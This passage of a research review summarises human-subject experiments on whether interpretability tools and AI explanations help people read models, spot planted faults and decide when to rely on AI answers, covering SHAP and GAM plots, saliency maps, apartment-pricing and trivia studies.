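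The survey also included four questions that tested whether people could read the plots, such as which feature ranked third. Rearranging the feature names did not affect how accurately people answered, as one would expect, since the right answer was whatever the plot showed. GAM users answered more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong.

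This is good evidence for the GAM software but weaker evidence for GAMs themselves, because SHAP was explaining a different model of similar accuracy and the two packages draw their plots differently. Some of the researchers had also helped build the GAM software.

People can pick out the third-ranked feature without understanding much. When the researchers asked what the score axis meant, only 6% of people could explain it accurately for a single prediction, and only 2% could for the ranking of features over the whole dataset. About half did not understand the axes, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true answers in the data.

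### Why people accepted the plots

Many participants accepted the plots without question. They treated a clear chart as a reason to believe the model, although the chart only showed what the model did. Some overlooked that different plots had different scales, and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

When a plot showed something surprising, people could usually think of a reason for it, so being able to explain a plot was a poor check on the model. One survey participant approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. If the plot had shown lower predictions, the same person could have pointed out that many widowed people have retired. Another participant gave a sensible explanation, involving education, marriage and work, of plots whose names the researchers had rearranged.

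The tools' popularity also reassured people. One SHAP user in the first study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed the tool showed them for a reason. Wide use may be some evidence that the software calculates its scores correctly, but it cannot show that the ages in a particular dataset are real.

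Two of the 11 participants had the opposite problem and made too little use of the tool. One of them could not work out how SHAP arrived at its scores and eventually gave up on it. (AI agents also underuse their tools, as a later section describes.)

### Would they do better at their own jobs?

All the participants in the first study worked for one company. They rated their familiarity with the dataset at 2 out of 7 and had a single session to explore it. The survey reached people outside the company, but it took 44 minutes on average and did not let them run their own code. No one in either study faced real consequences for deploying a bad model. Data scientists who know their data and have weeks to work on it might well catch more problems.

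In a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) tested part of this objection by repeating the first study with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. Baghele used data on credit applicants and planted most of the same faults in it. This time nine of the ten noticed the spike, which was at 78 months in the feature for the age of applicants' credit records. The participants rated their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85 out of 7, and none relied on the tool's popularity.

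These results are somewhat more encouraging. One participant noticed the duplicate categories, two noticed the redundant features and one noticed the arbitrary bands, so knowing the subject did not help participants much with faults that are not obvious on a plot. They were reluctant to deploy the model partly because of its low accuracy, which they could see without any explanation. One participant who noticed the spike called it interesting and wondered aloud why it happened, but then gave the top rating for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable.

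Some of the bank's staff also struggled with the chart that ranks features by the average size of their scores, whether positive or negative. One participant assumed that it showed only positive effects and could not decide whether it was correct.

Most of the evidence on practitioners comes from 2020 to 2023, and more recent field evidence consists largely of interviews. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who worked with language models and other text systems. SHAP and LIME were the most common tools, and 11 of the 15 considered their methods insufficient for their needs. Interviewees found it hard to judge whether an explanation was good, and impractical to apply the usual methods to large language models. They sound much less trusting than the 2020 participants, but all of them had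 experience with explanation methods, and what people report in an interview may differ from what they do when they read a plot.

Post hoc methods remain common. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, only nine of whom relied on readable models alone.

### Training and better plots

Tool builders can reply that the studies tested poor plots and brief tutorials, and that clear labels, consistent scales and proper training might fix much of the trouble. The 2020 survey partly supports this reply. GAM plots were easier to read than SHAP plots, so design matters. People with more machine learning experience also read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with two months' experience worried about the spike, and another with four years' experience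 saw no red flags in rearranged plots.

Kaur and colleagues suggested that interactive tools might encourage people to think more slowly. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues later tested this idea in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They gave 119 practitioners a list of *Titanic* passengers and a model that predicted who survived. One group used ordinary code with no interpretability tool. The others used GAM plots, SHAP plots, or one of two interactive tools made by Microsoft and Google.

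People with the static plots spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the group without a tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. This result is stronger than those of 2020, because the earlier study had no comparison group and so could not show that the tools made anyone perform worse. People who used the interactive tools still settled for inaccurate answers, and found the work harder.

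The researchers' explanation is that people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. In their example, the model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger will survive, and the question is what change would reverse the prediction. Cutting the fare from about $50 to $10 reverses it. Raising the age to 70 does not, because first-class passengers had better chances, but it seems right to anyone who has seen that older passengers were less likely to survive. Running the model once with the new age would expose the mistake, but people have less reason to check when a plot already suggests an answer.

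In the experiment's exploratory analyses, neither experience nor a better understanding of the tool protected people from settling too early, so training may not be a simple remedy. If the harm comes from people making less effort, asking them to investigate the data before they open the tool may help more than redesigning its plots, though the experiment did not test this.

In the newest study, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists use SHAP on the *Titanic* data and found no advantage for experts on a reading test. Novices answered 81% of the questions correctly and experts 74%, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Novices tended to look through all the plots and used them to guide their work, while experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted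 the plots selectively. The experts' habit may be safer with a faulty model, but the questions did not test for planted faults. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so few of the experts can have had long careers.

Naqvi and colleagues had to abandon their first round of recruitment because most of the people they interviewed knew far less than their test scores suggested and used generative AI during the sessions. Problems like these have presumably made online studies of practitioners harder to trust.

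Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) make a more modest argument for training in *From Discovery to Adoption*. They studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company, then showed early designs for learning aids to seven. They concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who benefit from regular instruction within the tools they use. This is plausible, since a data scientist may go months between uses of a method and forget what its scores mean. But the proposal is based on interviews and early designs, and still needs a test of whether people who receive such instruction find more faults.

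### Cues that no one suspects

Anyone who plotted the effect of age could see the spike at 38, but an explanation of one prediction shows much less. The scores for a 50-year-old, for example, don't show what the model does at 38. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked whether explanations reveal a spurious cue to someone who does not already suspect it. A spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

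The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class as a cue. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the pictures switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as faulty. With a normal network, fewer than 10% switched.

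When a picture contained the tag, the faulty networks' saliency maps highlighted it, but the normal networks' maps often did too. For the dog photographs, the researchers measured how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. Across four attribution methods, average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty networks and from 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones, so a practitioner who saw a bright tag would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and the methods could not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

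Someone who doesn't suspect a fault may also examine only pictures without the tag. The maps for those pictures did not reveal the fault, because a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned one group about possible spurious cues and left the other group to find out alone. The participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds:

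- SmoothGrad, which produces saliency maps;
- a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction;
- TCAV, which measures how much a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes, matters to a class.

People who had not been warned gave faulty models a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have made them somewhat more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale and far from a rejection. People who saw the ranking of training pictures also gave normal models a median of 3, so the ranking did not help them distinguish faulty models from normal ones. Among people who had been warned, only TCAV users clearly rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2. TCAV tests only the concepts its user chooses, so it is most useful to people who already suspect the right problem.

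*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation can expose an unknown cue, and argues that some may be effective. They may be, but researchers who plant a cue can compare a faulty network with a normal one, while a practitioner usually has only one network and does not know whether it is faulty.

### Where suspicion comes from at work

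In most companies, people other than the data scientist might also suspect a problem with a model. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports on interviews with 22 people at 20 companies, where people in several roles shared the work of understanding a model. Builders train the model. "Breakers", such as doctors, product managers and auditors, know the subject or the law and look for problems. Consumers use the model's outputs to make decisions. One person may have more than one role.

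This division of work makes the laboratory results look a little less bleak. The participants in the 2020 study examined the spike alone, but a colleague who knew about wages might have questioned it at once, as researchers who knew some medicine questioned the asthma rule. Hong and colleagues found that such conversations began before the model was built, when builders asked business analysts which features made sense, and continued after the company started using it. A physician described feedback meetings about every three weeks. On this account, people understand a model partly by comparing their mental models of the problem, so they don't have to rely on a single plot.

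The builder still has to explain the plots to everyone else. Many interviewees found this difficult, which is plausible if only a few per cent of data scientists can say what the score axis means. Some also distrusted the tools. A data scientist in finance got very different results each time LIME ran, and considered SHAP more consistent but still only an estimate. Another interviewee, who researched how people use such systems, wanted to try hypothetical cases on the model and see what it did.

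Sharing the work can also spread false confidence. Builders often used explanations to win the trust of managers, auditors and customers, and some interviewees said that just including an explanation reassured people because it suggested the team had been careful. One warned that when enough colleagues say a system can be trusted, others build on it without checking, and assumptions accumulate. A breaker who hears that the builder has examined the SHAP plots may look less closely at the model, even if the builder saw a spike at 38 and decided it made sense.

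## Experiments on whether people can predict and correct a model they can see into

The data scientists in the previous section mostly had to judge whether a model seemed reasonable, which people can disagree about. Asking people to predict the model's output for a new case is a better test of understanding, because the question has a definite answer. Researchers can then reveal the output and ask people for their own estimate, to see whether they notice when the model is badly wrong.

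*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Seeing a model's internals made people worse at catching its large mistakes (see the first section).

### Pricing apartments

The participants were laypeople in the United States. They estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a model that used two features:

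price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

A second model kept these weights and adjusted for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment. Four groups therefore differed only in whether their model used two features or eight, and whether they could see its weights. A fifth group had no model.

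In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real sale price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The researchers measured three things:

- how far people's guesses were from the model's prediction;
- how far their own estimates were from the model's prediction on ten ordinary apartments, where following the model paid off;
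- how far their own estimates were from it on two odd apartments, where the model's price was much too high.

They expected people to predict the visible two-feature model best and to follow it most closely. They also suspected that people who saw the weights would catch more of the model's mistakes. Only the expectation about prediction proved correct. The averages for the ten ordinary apartments were:

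| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
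| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights predicted the model's prices much better than anyone else. People who saw eight did worse than those who saw none, although they could have calculated the exact price. Few people will multiply and add eight pairs of numbers for each apartment. A weighted sum of eight features is about as simple as learned models get, so making a model readable doesn't ensure that people will manage to read it.

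Predicting the model better did not lead people to follow it more. The researchers found no significant difference in how closely people followed the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. If anything, people who saw weights strayed slightly further from the model's price, by about $160,000 on average compared with $148,000. The model's own average error on these apartments was about $180,000, lower than that of any group, so people lost accuracy by changing its price, as Paul did in the first section's example. All the groups with a model still did far better than the group without one.

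### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

One of the odd apartments was invented. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model valued it at $1,516,000. With one bathroom the price would have been $816,000, so the model added $700,000 for two bathrooms that hardly anyone would want. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who did not (p = 0.003), even though seeing the weight of $350,000 per bathroom seems likely to help a person notice the problem. The effect was small, and visibility of the weights explained just under 1% of the variation in how far people strayed from the model's price.

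The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, while the models predicted about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People who had a model made larger errors here than people who had none, and those who saw the weights made larger errors than those who did not. But the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, perhaps because this measure ignored whether an estimate was above or below that price.

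The researchers worried that New York prices had confused people, so they divided all the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. They found the same main results. People who saw the weights once again stayed closer to the model's mistaken price for the three-bathroom apartment, and this time visibility explained about 3% of the variation.

### Anchoring or overload?

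In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without a model, then went through them again with one. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the model's price that a person moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a model price of $900,000 and settles on $850,000 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The group averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64, again with no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no difference either. Surprisingly, people who saw the weights were now no worse at correcting the price of either odd apartment.

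The researchers suggested two reasons. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of what the model would predict stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. Those who could work out the formula would have guessed near $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment. People with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw their own first estimate, which they had made before they encountered the model.

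The other suggested reason was information overload. The weights on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment, so they missed the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants had already considered each apartment without the model.

The fourth experiment tested these ideas on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. No one had to guess the model's price, so there was no guess to anchor on. Half the participants saw a message that flagged odd apartments as possible outliers. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

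| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Weights visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse again, by about $110,000 on each apartment. Participants did not guess the model's price in this experiment, so anchoring on their own guess cannot explain the result, though it may have added to the harm in the first two experiments. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it shrank to about $50,000 and was no longer statistically significant, which is weaker evidence that the gap was eliminated.

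The warning's success suggests that attention was the problem, but two weights seem too few to overload anyone. If the amount of detail were the cause, eight weights should have had a larger effect than two. In the first experiment, though, the number of features made no significant difference to how far people strayed from the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment. Perhaps people check the price against the visible formula and accept it because the formula produced it. A warning would help in that case too, by giving people a reason to doubt the formula. The experiments cannot settle this, because the researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned.

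The warning was more useful than transparency for catching this kind of mistake. It also helped people who could not see the weights, and a program can flag unusual inputs without access to a model's internals.

### Predicting a neural network

Anyone can calculate the apartment model's output from its weights, but with a neural network, people usually have only a post hoc explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tried to isolate how much such explanations help people predict a model's output. In earlier tests, people could often predict correctly for other reasons. A LIME explanation, for example, can display the model's predicted probability, which reveals the answer. And when a model is usually right, people can predict its output fairly well by answering the question themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore didn't show people explanations of the outputs they had to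 predict, and chose test cases so that the model was right on only half of them.

Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of two small networks, one that judged film reviews and one that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They made predictions before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation:

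- LIME;
- Anchor, a rule that makes the output very likely whenever it applies;
- a prototype, meaning a similar training example, with the features that made it similar;
- a series of small edits that eventually reverses the output;
- a combination of all four.

LIME raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points, from a starting average of 71%. Prototypes raised accuracy by about 10 points when people predicted the effect of a change to the input. No method clearly helped with film reviews. The combination was among the explanations people rated most highly, but it barely raised accuracy on the census records. People's ratings generally did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

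These gains are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. Hase and Bansal also made 20 such comparisons. Two passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and chance alone would produce one on average.

In one of their failures, the network judged a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The researchers then changed several words, including that one, and the network's output became negative. Anchor's rule described what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help people predict the output once the word was gone. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people had seen an explanation of one kind or another.

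Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. Everyone saw 12 similar examples per picture with the network's results, and half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045).

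Neither score is impressive. The network classified 10 of the 14 pictures as containing the animal, sometimes wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. People expected the network to be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct in only 43%. They did worse than chance at predicting its mistakes, where a good mental model matters most.

The maps did change what people noticed. When people were asked what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by those with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for those without maps. Brightness and contrast can also affect a network's output, but a map can't highlight them because they are properties of the whole picture.

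### Ranges of changes

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output. For example, a house-price model would predict €50,000 less if the living area were 95 square metres. An interval-based version gives a range instead, such as 90 to 100 square metres. The range is meant to convey more about how the model behaves than a single point does.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested this on 236 people recruited online. The model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and it predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. Each person received interval counterfactuals, single-point counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation, and completed three sets of tasks:

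1. In 20 trials, they saw the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. In 20 more, they saw only the house's features and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction.
3. In 30 more, they chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price. The researchers hid three of the ten features in half of these trials.

In the first set, people shown intervals estimated true prices more accurately than people given no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the study's adjusted scale. Röber and colleagues treat this as a gain in understanding, but people could also have improved by moving their estimates closer to the model's prediction, which was on the screen. In the second set, which tests understanding more directly, none of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the model.

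In the third set, people with intervals chose the model more often than people with no explanation, but only when they could see all ten features. With three hidden, the difference was not significant. People in every group then left most of the decisions to the model, probably because they knew less about the house, so there were fewer decisions an explanation could change. The researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the extra reliance is not evidence of calibrated trust.

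The paper's claim that intervals are superior to the other explanations goes further than its results. Intervals did better than no explanation, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant.

### Matching the explanation to the model

The best kind of explanation may depend on how the model's features affect its output. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people simplified versions of small neural networks with six features, either as a weighted sum or as a decision tree. Weights helped most with a network that assessed wine, whose features had roughly linear effects, while trees helped most with one that classified mushrooms, whose features did not. This could explain why earlier comparisons of rules and weights disagreed.

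People also found it harder to choose a change that would reverse the output than to predict the output. In sessions where 24 students thought aloud, some did rough sums with the largest weights and ignored the rest. Others looked only at whether each weight was positive or negative. To reverse an output, some reused a change from an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one.

Making an explanation more faithful does not always help people predict a model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a dip. A heatmap marked the stretch, and the researchers controlled how much of it the heatmap covered. People predicted the class correctly 69% of the time when the heatmap was fully correct, 62.5% when it was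 85% correct, 54% when it was 70% correct, and 52.5% when it was 55% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

The average of 69% combines people who did well with people who remained close to guessing. Only 14 of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps could describe the rule afterwards. The rule was simple and the heatmaps were as faithful as the researchers could make them, but most people did not work out what to look for inside the highlighted stretch.

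People's predictions improved most clearly for models with few features, especially the two-feature apartment model, where the explanation was the model itself. Evidence from large language models is thinner. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 language model, would answer a changed version of a yes-or-no question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to one about a sports car. When people also saw GPT-4's written explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

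Larger studies would help, but they are expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to use language models instead of people to make the predictions (covered in a later section). In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time.

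## Experiments on when explanations lead people to rely on AI

People can use a model well without being able to predict it, as long as they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. An explanation might directly help them do this. In the first section's example, Paul rejects answers more or less at random. An explanation could make him like Ines, who can usually tell when the model is wrong, but it could also make him like Ruth, who accepts every answer.

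In several experiments up to about 2020, people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments of this kind and found that in every one, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it was helping. In one experiment, people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 51% by themselves and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI's own accuracy was 87%. When an AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes people follow its recommendations will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI.

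### Explanations that raised acceptance of wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments to remove this shortcut. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as an average person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT.

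Some participants saw the AI's answer with its confidence, a percentage estimating how likely the answer is to be right. Others also saw an explanation. For most of those judging reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME scored as most important. For the LSAT, it was a sentence or two of argument based on a test-preparation book.

The AI's advice helped, but adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answers and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong. They did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

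Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. The researchers suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task on their own, and that seeing a few obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

They also tried showing evidence for both answers. In one version, the screen also highlighted words that favoured the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One reason may be that the AI was usually right even when it was unsure. It had judged 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set correctly, so a reader who simply disagreed more often would have lost more correct answers than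 they gained.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that the effect of explanations on overreliance depends on effort. People overrely on AI when they accept its wrong answers, and the obvious conclusion had been that explanations make them do so. The researchers suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer unchecked if checking takes too much effort.

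As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a right answer earns someone $1 and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answers unchecked earns an average of 80 cents each for no effort. If doing the task alone or checking the explanation carefully always gives the right answer, either would earn the full dollar, but would be worth doing only if the person thinks the extra 20 cents justifies the effort.

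| Cost of doing the task | Cost of checking the explanation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10 cents | Does the task | Does the task or checks |
| 40 cents | 40 cents | Accepts unchecked | Accepts unchecked |
| 40 cents | 10 cents | Accepts unchecked | Checks |

The explanation reduces overreliance only in the last row. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that earlier experiments mostly resembled the second row. For example, a written explanation of an answer about a passage takes about as much effort to read as the passage itself. If an AI explains its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the ingredients, the user still has to guess the calories in each one.

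Researchers tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because finding a route usually takes much longer than following one already drawn. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. On harder ones, people given explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people given only the AI's answer, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. This fits the example, because a reward of $2 would make checking worthwhile at any cost below 40 cents.

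This is good evidence that people do not overrely on AI simply because they are gullible or lazy. But the account also suggests how an explanation could do harm. In the example, checking is worthwhile if its cost is less than *R*(1 − *p*), where *R* is the reward and *p* is how often the person believes the AI is right. Someone who believes the AI is right 95% of the time should not spend 10 cents' worth of effort on checking, because the expected gain is only 5 cents. An explanation that makes the AI seem more competent without making its answers easier to check would lead to less checking. The maze experiments did not test the effects of trust, so this is a conjecture, though it would fit the results for beer reviews and the LSAT.

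Many important decisions also differ from mazes, where a person can check an answer by following the route. No one can check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the event has not happened yet. An explanation may show a judge which facts the model used, but it cannot make the prediction easy to verify.

### What people add to an AI's answers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. This would be expected if people often cannot tell which answers to reject, since rejecting answers from a more accurate partner does more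 harm than rejecting those from a weaker one.

The average covers very different situations, and a recent study of trivia players shows how people and AI can combine more successfully. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on tournaments in which nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. The questions were meant to be hard for both people and AI, but in different ways. In one phase, a team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 such decisions.

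The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59% of the time, and at least one of the two AI teammates was right 78% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, which is better than the 78% they would have scored by always following the right AI when there was one. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and missed a correct AI answer in 3.9%.

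Explanations seem to have played a small part in this. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what the teams relied on when they revised an answer. They relied on agreement between AIs in 55% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35%, explanations in 4%, and confidence figures in 2%. The confidence figures deserved little attention, because when people and AI disagreed, following the more confident AI was close to guessing.

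Agreement from an AI could also mislead the teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team usually kept its wrong answer, failing to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time.

When explanations did matter, the players sometimes responded to the wrong features. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question, and of how coherent its reasoning was, predicted well whether the answer was correct. But the players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or shared wording with the question. Whether an explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. Teams also gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues.

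The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the AIs that cited clues may have been better in other ways. All the players were also experts at the task. They could often recognize a correct answer even if they could not have produced it, which makes checking easy.

In another phase of the game, teams had to decide before seeing an AI's answer whether to let it respond. They could mute an AI for the rest of a match, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so than they would have by leaving their AIs active. But teams made 73% of these decisions later than ideal, often after the AI had lost them points.

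### Arguments from language models

Unlike trivia experts, many people ask a language model questions because they can't work out the answer themselves, and they may see a fluent argument along with the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to reproduce this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

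There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The results were:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
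| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell the difference. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the trace also made as many correct judgements as those who saw the two-sided argument.

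The researchers also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 41%, among those who saw both sides. The participants had little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones, and every kind of explanation seems to have helped at least a little.

None of these differences is well established. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and chance alone would often produce a gap like the one between 54.2% and 46.9%. Two-sided arguments are promising, but the experiment needs repeating with many more people.

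It is also unclear how such arguments would help. A separate language model wrote arguments for and against every answer, including the correct ones. In the researchers' example, the argument against a correct solution to an integral listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that the solution contained any of them. A reader who knows some calculus could check for those mistakes, but the list may only remind other readers that the answer could be wrong.

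People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace, although the argument came from a different model that had not solved the problem. (A later section discusses whether reasoning traces are faithful.) When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers but judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they did not find it helpful.

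### Evidence that people can open

An AI can also show people the material behind its answer and let them judge for themselves. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people who assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was right on half the claims. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

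| | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

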